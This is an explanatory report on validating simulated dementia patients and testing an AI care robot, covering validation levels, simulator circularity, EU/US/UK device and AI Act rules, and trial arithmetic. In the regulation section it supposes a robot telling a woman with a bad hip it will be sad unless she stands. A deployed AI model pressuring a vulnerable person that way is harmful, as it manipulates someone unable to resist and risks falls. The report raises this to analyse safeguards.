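The team trained software to tell patients from healthy people on each test. They had real healthy speakers only for the picture description, so they used a language model to generate healthy speakers' answers for the other three.

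| Test | Healthy comparison | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 243 real transcripts | 79% | 0.878 |
| Recalling a story | 200 machine-written | 100% | 1.000 |
| Listing words | 235 machine-written | 100% | 1.000 |
| Making sentences | 236 machine-written | 100% | 1.000 |

*From Smaili and colleagues. AUC is the chance that a random patient gets a higher score than a random healthy person, so 0.5 is guesswork.*

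The perfect scores are the least informative because transcribed speech differs from machine-written text in many ways unrelated to Alzheimer's disease, and the software only had to spot one of them. Smaili and colleagues accept this explanation and do not claim that the scores would carry over to real people.

In a separate test, one language model played six fictional patients with Alzheimer's disease and another judged each patient's stage from their answers. The second model judged four correctly but rated the two mildest patients as moderate. Because the patients were fictional, even a perfect score would have shown only that the two models' outputs were consistent with each other, not that they matched real patients.

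### Nine fictional profiles

A persona is a fictional profile that designers use to picture the people they are designing for. In *Evaluation of Personas and Daily Activity Maps to Inform Clinical Care*, Nyamathi, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) present nine personas they wrote as part of a project to build a robot that can talk to agitated people. Each persona comes with a map of the person's day that marks possible triggers for agitation and falls. The team based the personas on their own experience and on people who had lived in care homes where team members worked.

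Fifteen people rated the profiles: nine nurses, nursing researchers and care workers, two family carers, two doctors and two robot designers. They made 36 evaluations, scoring 12 statements from 1 to 5. The median overall score was 4.79 for the personas and 4.76 for the maps. Completeness scored lowest, at 4.50 and 4.38.

These scores do not show that the profiles are accurate, because each rater scored only the profiles that felt familiar, up to three. A nurse who has looked after several withdrawn women will tend to pick the withdrawn woman and find her believable, and she does not have to score a profile she doubts. The raters also came from the team's professional network, which probably made them score more generously. At least three raters chose each profile, so none can have been outlandish, but testing accuracy would require checking the profiles against real people, for example by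 recording whether residents like Norman become agitated at the times on his map.

No person with dementia rated the profiles. Nyamathi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest involving people with mild dementia in future. These raters could describe how it feels to be hurried or corrected, which a nurse can only infer.

As with the simulator, the comments are more useful than the scores. Raters wanted to know what upsets Denise, whether one man could walk without a wheelchair and whether another had a commode. A robot without this information could encourage someone to stand when they cannot, so the gaps are more serious than one would expect from a score of 4.50.

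One woman hates having her pad changed, and a nurse recommended telling her that you love her, which calms her down. The nurse added that the staff really do love her. A robot trained on such advice could say the same thing, but coming from a robot it would be false.

### Four levels of validation

Validation means evidence that a simulation matches the real people it stands for. There are four levels, each harder to reach than the last.

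| Level | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks realistic | Do people who know dementia well find it believable? | Ratings by clinicians, carers and people with dementia, who do not choose what they rate |
| 2. Matches recorded behaviour | Do actions occur as often, and in the same order, as in real care? | Comparison with recordings of people whose data did not go into the simulator |
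| 3. Covers danger | Does it include rare behaviour that could injure someone? | Incident reports, near misses and carers' accounts |
| 4. Predicts performance | Do systems that do well in simulation do well with real people? | Tests of the same systems in both |

None of these simulations has got past level 1. The daily-activities simulator and DemMA reach it, though their raters found faults. Zhang and colleagues' system also reaches it, because human raters found it more authentic than its rivals. The personas reach it only weakly, because raters chose their own. MEMOR-E's simulated patients do not reach it, because only another language model rated them. The actors in the training films probably look realistic, but Sheikholeslami and colleagues did not compare them with real patients. Healthy volunteers who act out mistakes in dressing have not been compared with real patients either.

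Level 2 is within reach, because some of the recordings needed for it exist. Let pᵢ be the share of real behaviour that falls into category i, and qᵢ the simulator's share. The mismatch is

D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. In the 197 meals, about 48% of residents' behaviours were difficulties with chewing or swallowing, 21% were resistance, 18% were positive and 13% were other difficulties with eating. Suppose an agreeable simulator produced 10%, 5%, 70% and 15%. D would be 0.54, so more than half of its behaviour would have to change to match.

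A simulator can also reproduce the right proportion of each behaviour but put events in the wrong order. Liu, Perkhounkova and colleagues looked at what residents did in the 5, 10 and 15 seconds after each kind of action by staff. Residents were more likely to behave positively just after staff had attended to their needs, but they were also more likely to resist, perhaps because the help did not suit them. A language model trained on care manuals might well simulate residents who always respond well to kindness. Comparing its sequences with these recordings would reveal that error.

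Level 3 partly conflicts with level 2, because a simulator that matches ordinary meals will almost never produce choking. Testers have to add rare events deliberately and then weight the results by how often those events really happen. Song and colleagues admit that DemMA's dialogues may leave out rare behaviour.

For level 4, a developer could start by checking the simulator against a completed trial. Given COACH's rules, a good handwashing simulator should predict that people who dry their hands slowly will hear a prompt to start again with the soap. There seems to be no published test of this kind for dementia. Results for software assistants are discouraging. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real people in four countries and found that the simulated users were more polite and asked more questions. They were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African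 American Vernacular English, and the gap widened with age.

### Training and testing on the same simulation

Suppose a simulated woman always drinks after the second prompt because the underlying model is biased towards agreement. A robot trained with this simulator learns to prompt twice. When the developers test it on new conversations with the same simulator, it succeeds nearly every time, so the test doesn't reveal that the robot will prompt a real woman again after she closes her mouth to refuse.

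Developers usually guard against this sort of overconfidence by keeping some data back for the final test. That doesn't help here, because the same software produced both sets of conversations and they share its mistakes.

Choosing the best of many versions makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a robot, all of which would succeed with 70% of real people. If the simulator's score for each version is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the top version will score about 82% on average. The developer will pick that version and expect it to succeed with 82% of real people, although it is no better than the others.

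Much of this research has a milder form of circularity. GPT-4o was used to select the questions in DementiaCare-Bench and was then one of the 12 models tested, so Sheikholeslami and colleagues warn against comparing its score directly with the others. DemMA's training dialogues and some of its ratings came from language models. Using a different model as the judge helps only partly, since most models were trained on the same textbooks and websites. The only real remedy is to run the final test on people, or on recordings of people, who played no part in building either the robot or the simulator.

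### A safer first screen

Simulators are still worth using because they let developers safely test situations that would be unethical to create with real patients. For example, a simulated patient can insist to a medication robot that he hasn't taken tablets he swallowed an hour ago. If the robot then talks him through a second dose, the developers have quickly found a serious fault without hurting anyone. They can repeat the test every time they change the software.

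A failure like this is informative even if the simulator is crude, because some real people do forget that they have taken their pills, and the developers don't need to know how many to learn from it. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it covers only what the simulator happened to do.

Suppose 40 of every 100 prototypes are unsafe, and a mediocre simulator catches 60% of the unsafe ones and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It would stop 24 unsafe prototypes and pass 16 unsafe and 54 safe ones. Of the prototypes that reach people, 23% would then be unsafe, compared with 40% without the simulator. That is a worthwhile reduction for a cheap test, but nearly a quarter of the prototypes that pass would still be unsafe, so passing should only qualify a prototype for the next, closely supervised test.

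The simulators produce words and labels, so they can test a reminder robot's conversation or a chatbot's advice to a carer, but not whether a camera can detect a full mouth or how hard a robot pulls on a sleeve. Carers could also use the simulators to practise responding to a refusal before they face one. Level 1 may be nearly enough for this, because a human carer will notice when a real person behaves differently from the simulation.

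## Approval rules and the tests a system should pass first

Suppose a company builds a waist-high talking robot for care homes. Every two or three hours it rolls up to a resident with dementia, suggests a trip to the toilet and leads the way to the door. It alerts a care worker when the resident stands up, and again if they have not come out after ten minutes. It never touches anyone. Before selling the robot in the European Union, the United States or Britain, the company must decide what purpose to claim for it.

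### One robot, three descriptions

Medical-device law covers products with a medical purpose, and regulators judge that purpose mainly from the maker's claims. The same robot can therefore face very different requirements depending on what its maker claims it does.

| The maker's claim | Likely status | Proof of benefit needed before sale |
|---|---|---|
| "Encourages healthy daily routines" (wellness) | Not a medical device in the EU or Britain; possibly exempt in the US | None |
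| "Reminds residents at times that staff choose" (reminder) | Probably not a medical device, unless the maker sells it as a remedy for dementia or incontinence | None |
| "Reduces incontinence in people with dementia" (medical) | Medical device | Clinical evidence in the EU and Britain; in the US, often a comparison with a device already on sale |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under *General Wellness* (2026), guidance it issued in January, the FDA does not intend to check low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle. The purposes it lists include sleep, relaxation and mental acuity, but not continence. The policy can cover products that send alerts, such as software that warns a relative or healthcare provider about unhealthy eating, but not if the alerts recommend specific clinical action.

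The product must also be low risk. A robot that gets unsteady people out of their chairs ought to fail that test, but the company might argue that a talking robot passes, because most of the FDA's examples of risky products involve technologies such as lasers, implants and needles. The guidance also states that a product's inclusion does not establish that it is safe or effective, so a care home manager should not treat the word "wellness" as evidence of either.

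The reminder version is harder to classify. In the EU, a product that compensates for a disability can be a medical device, so a company that advertises its reminders as a substitute for failing memory may have made one without meaning to. Sales material also counts, so even a single slide claiming that the robot leads to fewer wet beds could change its legal status.

Dropping the medical claim would cost the company less than proving it. The company could delete the sentence about incontinence and avoid the clinical evidence without changing the robot, but a resident who fell on the way to the toilet would be hurt just as badly.

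### The EU rules in December 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes some systems as "high-risk". Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and let humans oversee the system. These duties were due to start in 2026 and 2027, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Next date |
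|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | In force | Parliament aims to vote on a revision in early 2027 |
| AI Act: ban on exploiting vulnerability | In force since 2 February 2025 | – |
| AI Act: telling people they are dealing with an AI | In force since 2 August 2026 | – |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for listed uses, such as emotion recognition | Postponed | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in medical devices | Postponed | 2 August 2028 |
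| Machinery law | Old directive still in force | New regulation from January 2027, with AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |

The medical version of the robot will be high-risk only if an independent body has to check it before sale. Makers of the lowest class of medical device do their own checks, so the high-risk duties don't apply to them. The European Commission has proposed taking medical devices out of the part of the AI Act where these duties apply directly (text reproduced by the doctors' association CPME, 2026). For now, according to the industry association MedTech Europe, the devices remain under both the AI Act and medical device law. Negotiations on the revision were still at an early stage in mid-2026, according to a progress report from the Council of the European Union.

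The rules have already changed for machinery, which includes robots with motors and wheels even if they have no medical purpose. According to the law firm Cooley, most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions will no longer apply directly to these robots. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

These will apply only to AI that is a "safety component" or is itself a machine that needs an outside check. The July amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, and its introduction excludes AI meant solely for user assistance or convenience. The company might therefore describe its standing-up alert as a convenience for staff, but the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people. If staff rely on the alert to know that an unsteady man is on his feet, its failure endangers him.

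If the company lawfully sells one unit before the high-risk duties start, a loophole lets it keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, which might include a robot made for council-run homes. For other systems, a company that finds a serious fault in 2029 has a reason to patch it rather than do a proper redesign, which could trigger the duties.

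The ban on exploiting vulnerability already applies to every version of the robot. The ban covers AI that exploits a person's age or disability and materially distorts their behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Politely suggesting that someone use the toilet would not break the ban, but the robot might break it by telling a woman with a bad hip that it will be sad unless she gets up. Because the threshold of significant harm is high, the ban probably does not cover a robot that merely nags or embarrasses people.

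Companies often show that a robot is safe by following a technical standard. In June 2026, the current edition of ISO 13482 was still ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in final approval, but the testing company Intertek already refers to a 2026 edition in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The company should ask its test laboratory which edition it uses. The new edition does not cover medical applications, so the choice of safety standard depends partly on whether the maker claims a medical use for the robot.

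### What "FDA-registered" means for PARO

The robotic seal PARO is the nearest American precedent because it is a robot sold with medical claims. Its entry in the US device database, AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* (2020), mentions dementia, agitation and wandering, and classes it as a biofeedback device. PARO squeaks when stroked, which does not obviously fit the official definition of such a device. Innolitics' *21 CFR 882.5050 — Device, Biofeedback* reproduces that definition, which describes an instrument that gives a patient a signal about something like muscle activity or skin temperature so that they can learn to control it.

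Biofeedback devices are exempt from the FDA's usual review before sale if they are battery-powered, prescription-only, and meant for relaxation training and muscle re-education. PARO's entry gives no review number, and the FDA's *TPLC* page for this type of device lists reviews for three companies, none of them PARO's maker. But a copy of the maker's registration in beudamed's *FDA Registration* lists the product as not exempt. These records do not show whether the FDA ever reviewed evidence about PARO.

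*Meet Japanese Companies with Quality*, from Japan's trade promotion body, JETRO, correctly describes PARO as "registered" with the FDA. Registration identifies a product's maker to the agency and does not mean the agency has found that the product works. If the toilet robot's brochure says "FDA-registered", the care home should ask for trial results.

### Britain, and the care home's own duties

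Britain has its own device law, which also applies according to a product's stated purpose, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. Some EU rules remain in force in Northern Ireland, however, under the Windsor Framework. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026) told the Northern Ireland Assembly that the EU's Machinery Regulation is on the Framework's list of laws.

Care homes have duties however a robot is labelled. Regulations in England require providers to keep equipment safe, ensure that staff use it safely, and treat residents with dignity. Federal rules for American nursing homes require them to help residents who are continent on admission stay continent, unless their health makes that impossible. If a home left such a resident in a pad, the fact that a robot had offered to take her to the toilet would probably be a weak defence.

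In the EU, a care home that uses AI must take steps to help its staff understand it, but the July amendment does not require the home to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The EU postponed the home's more demanding duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee a high-risk system.

### Who has to report a near miss

At three in the morning, the robot prompts a man who should never stand without help. He gets up and staggers, and a passing care worker catches him. Nobody is hurt, but he might have broken his hip if the care worker hadn't been there.

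If the robot counts as a medical device in the United States, the nursing home would have had to report a death to both the FDA and the maker, and a serious injury to the maker, according to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, gives a deadline of ten work days. Homes do not have to report malfunctions that cause no serious injury, as Endovascular Today pointed out in 2006. The maker must report a malfunction that could kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again, according to the software company Greenlight Guru, but it can do so only if the home tells it what happened. If the robot is a wellness product, the FDA does not intend to enforce any of these reporting rules.

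EU law also makes the maker mainly responsible for reporting incidents, including those that might have led to death or serious harm as well as those that did. The staggering man's near miss would count if a fault in the robot or its instructions contributed to it. In England, a care home must notify its regulator, the Care Quality Commission, of serious injuries, whatever equipment was involved, but it would normally record a near miss only in its own files.

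Public reports are also a poor guide to safety because many events go unreported and nobody records how often people use the device. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* warns that the reports therefore cannot establish how often an event happens or what caused it. A robot with no reports may be safe, or it may not be in use. The company should require homes in its contracts to log near misses and count every session, so that it can calculate the rate of near misses per session.

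### Six tests in order

The law gives the maker considerable freedom over how to test. A sensible programme for this robot would have six stages, and the maker should write down the stopping rules before seeing any results.

| Test | Question | Stop if | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | Do the sensors, brakes and alerts work, even when the network fails? | The robot loses an alert without warning anyone, or fails to brake | How people react |
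| Simulation | Does the robot respond safely to refusals and false beliefs? | It keeps pressing after a refusal, or tells someone to walk alone who needs help | How often such situations arise, or whether anyone falls |
| Healthy volunteers | Does it detect and move around real people correctly? | It hits anyone, or misses more staged events than the agreed limit | Whether people with dementia understand it or are afraid of it |
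| Supervised use with people with dementia | Can residents use it safely with a carer beside them? | Anyone is injured or badly distressed; for one resident, a second refusal | Rare injuries, or what happens with nobody nearby |
| Controlled trial | Do residents reach the toilet more often than with good ordinary care, without more falls? | Independent monitors find more harm in the robot group than the agreed limit | Very rare injuries, or results in homes with fewer staff |
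| Monitored use | How often do rare injuries happen, and do residents lose human contact? | The robot may have caused a death or serious injury; every unit of that model pauses | What would have happened without the robot |

Passing a test in simulation should count for little, because current simulated patients reach at most the first of the four levels of validation. Supervised use should start in the daytime with residents who stand steadily. It must later include residents who are unsteady or get agitated, or the robot will first be tested with them during ordinary use in the home. Supervised use requires consent, and the carer must have the authority to end any session without asking the engineers. The robot should repeat its bench tests after any significant software update.

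The controlled trial is the expensive part. Suppose 10% of residents fall in the bathroom over two months and the robot halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 430 people in each group if their falls were independent. They are not, because residents of one home share floors and staff, and the company would have to assign whole homes to each group. With 40 residents per home and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the number rises by a factor of

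1 + (40 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.78

to about 770 people, or 20 homes, in each group. A trial that counted successful trips to the toilet could be much smaller. The company could make that the main outcome and watch falls for signs of harm, as long as it does not then advertise the robot as preventing falls.

### Testing whether residents reject it

Before supervised use, the company needs to find out whether residents will tolerate having the robot near them. Some residents cannot fill in a questionnaire. In *An Acceptance Test for Assistive Robots*, Martín Rico, Rodríguez-Lera and colleagues (2020) had observers score each person's reactions instead.

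Twenty people with dementia, aged 39 to 88, each spent eight to ten minutes with the humanoid robot Pepper at a specialist centre in Salamanca, Spain. A therapist sat beside each person and asked at each stage how they felt and whether they wanted to go on. The robot was switched off at first. Then it moved, talked, offered games on its tablet and performed tai chi. An operator sitting behind them controlled the robot, including what it said. Observers behind a one-way mirror used a scale of 1 to 5 to answer 20 questions, such as whether the person was afraid to touch the robot or became restless when it moved.

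Average scores were 4.88 for willingness to touch the robot and 4.80 for reactions to its movement, but only 3.60 for dialogue, partly because people with poor hearing had trouble with its voice. Three people refused to play more than one game, which the researchers blame on an unresponsive touchscreen. Martín Rico and colleagues conclude that Pepper can move to the next phase of their project.

Average scores are the wrong basis for deciding whether to use the toilet robot. Pepper's average score for perceived sociability, which covers being comfortable with the robot and wanting to meet it again, was 4.36, but the lowest score was 1. At least one person apparently wanted no contact with Pepper, and a resident who felt that way about the toilet robot would encounter it several times a day. The test should determine whether each resident gets the robot, as well as whether the design goes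 forward.

Nobody in the study had an MMSE score below 14. People with lower scores tended to be more hesitant, so a group with severe dementia might well reject the robot more often. Participants knew only that a surprise was coming. This captures an honest first reaction, but it gives people no chance to decline in advance, and a surprise at a bedroom door at night could cause a fall. In a version of the study for the toilet robot, researchers should tell residents what is coming, test in the bedroom and corridor on several days, and use the robot's own software without a hidden operator.

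### What 120 sessions without an injury prove

Suppose the robot completes 120 supervised trips to the toilet without an injury. By the calculation used earlier for PARO, which statisticians call the rule of three, the upper limit for the chance of injury per trip is about 3/n after n trips without one. For 120 trips, that is 3/120, or 2.5%. In a home where 40 residents each use the toilet six times a day, that rate would mean six injuries a day. Nobody would expect a rate that high, but 120 trips are too few to rule it out.

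Lowering the limit to one injury in 10,000 sessions takes 30,000 sessions without an injury. That is 125 days of use by everyone in the same home, far longer than any supervised test, and the lower limit would still allow an injury there about every six weeks. Testing therefore has to include monitored use.

The rule also assumes independent sessions, and repeated sessions with the same few people are not independent. COACH's main trial had about 120 sessions, but only six residents. By the formula applied earlier to the mealtime videos, with 20 sessions each and a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 41 independent sessions:

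120 ÷ [1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1] ≈ 41

The upper limit then rises from 2.5% to about 7%. In the worst case, injury depends entirely on the person, and some residents would be hurt almost at once while the rest never would be. Six unharmed residents then count as only six observations, however often they use the robot, and the upper limit on the share of residents who would be hurt is 39% (calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/6), because 3/n is too rough for such a small sample). Recruiting 60 people for two sessions each would therefore provide much more evidence about safety than recruiting six people for 20 sessions each.

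### The harm done by waiting

Testing takes years, and people with dementia are getting poor care in the meantime. Hospital staff put incontinence pads on continent patients, and patients fall because nobody came to help them. If a robot works, each month of testing delays the help it could give them. Regulators can easily overlook this harm because nobody reports the lack of a robot as an incident.

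The objection is right that delay has a price, so the question is whether the information is worth it. Suppose the robot would serve 1,000 residents. A good robot would prevent five injuries a month among them, while a bad one would cause ten more, and the company is 80% confident that it has a good one. Immediate release would then prevent, on average,

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 injuries a month

A six-month trial prevents no injuries while it lasts. But if it reliably identifies a bad robot, which the company then scraps, testing first prevents an average of 0.8 × 5 = 4 injuries a month afterwards. After a year, testing first and immediate release have each prevented 24 injuries. Over five years, testing first prevents 216, compared with 120 for immediate release.

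That comparison assumes that without a trial nobody would ever notice a bad robot. If monitoring exposed it within a month, immediate release would prevent about 238 injuries in five years and would be the better policy. Much therefore depends on how quickly people notice harm. In a home with 40 residents, the bad robot would cause one extra injury every two and a half months, which staff could easily put down to bad luck. The injured person may be unable to explain that the robot told them to get up. Users of an ordinary consumer product would complain much sooner, so the case for a long trial would be weaker.

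A fair trial would compare the robot with good care from staff, because care can also improve without a robot. On one of the wards described earlier, a nurse got patients to the toilet by reorganising the first hour of the morning, which needed no approval. The trial could also introduce the robot to every home in random order, so that no home goes without it permanently.

In most places, the company could probably legally sell the reminder version now without proving any benefit. If it is worried about delay, it could start with a stationary unit that alerts staff when someone has stood up and never prompts anyone to leave a chair. That unit would need less testing than the full robot, but the company would still have to count its false alarms and misses.
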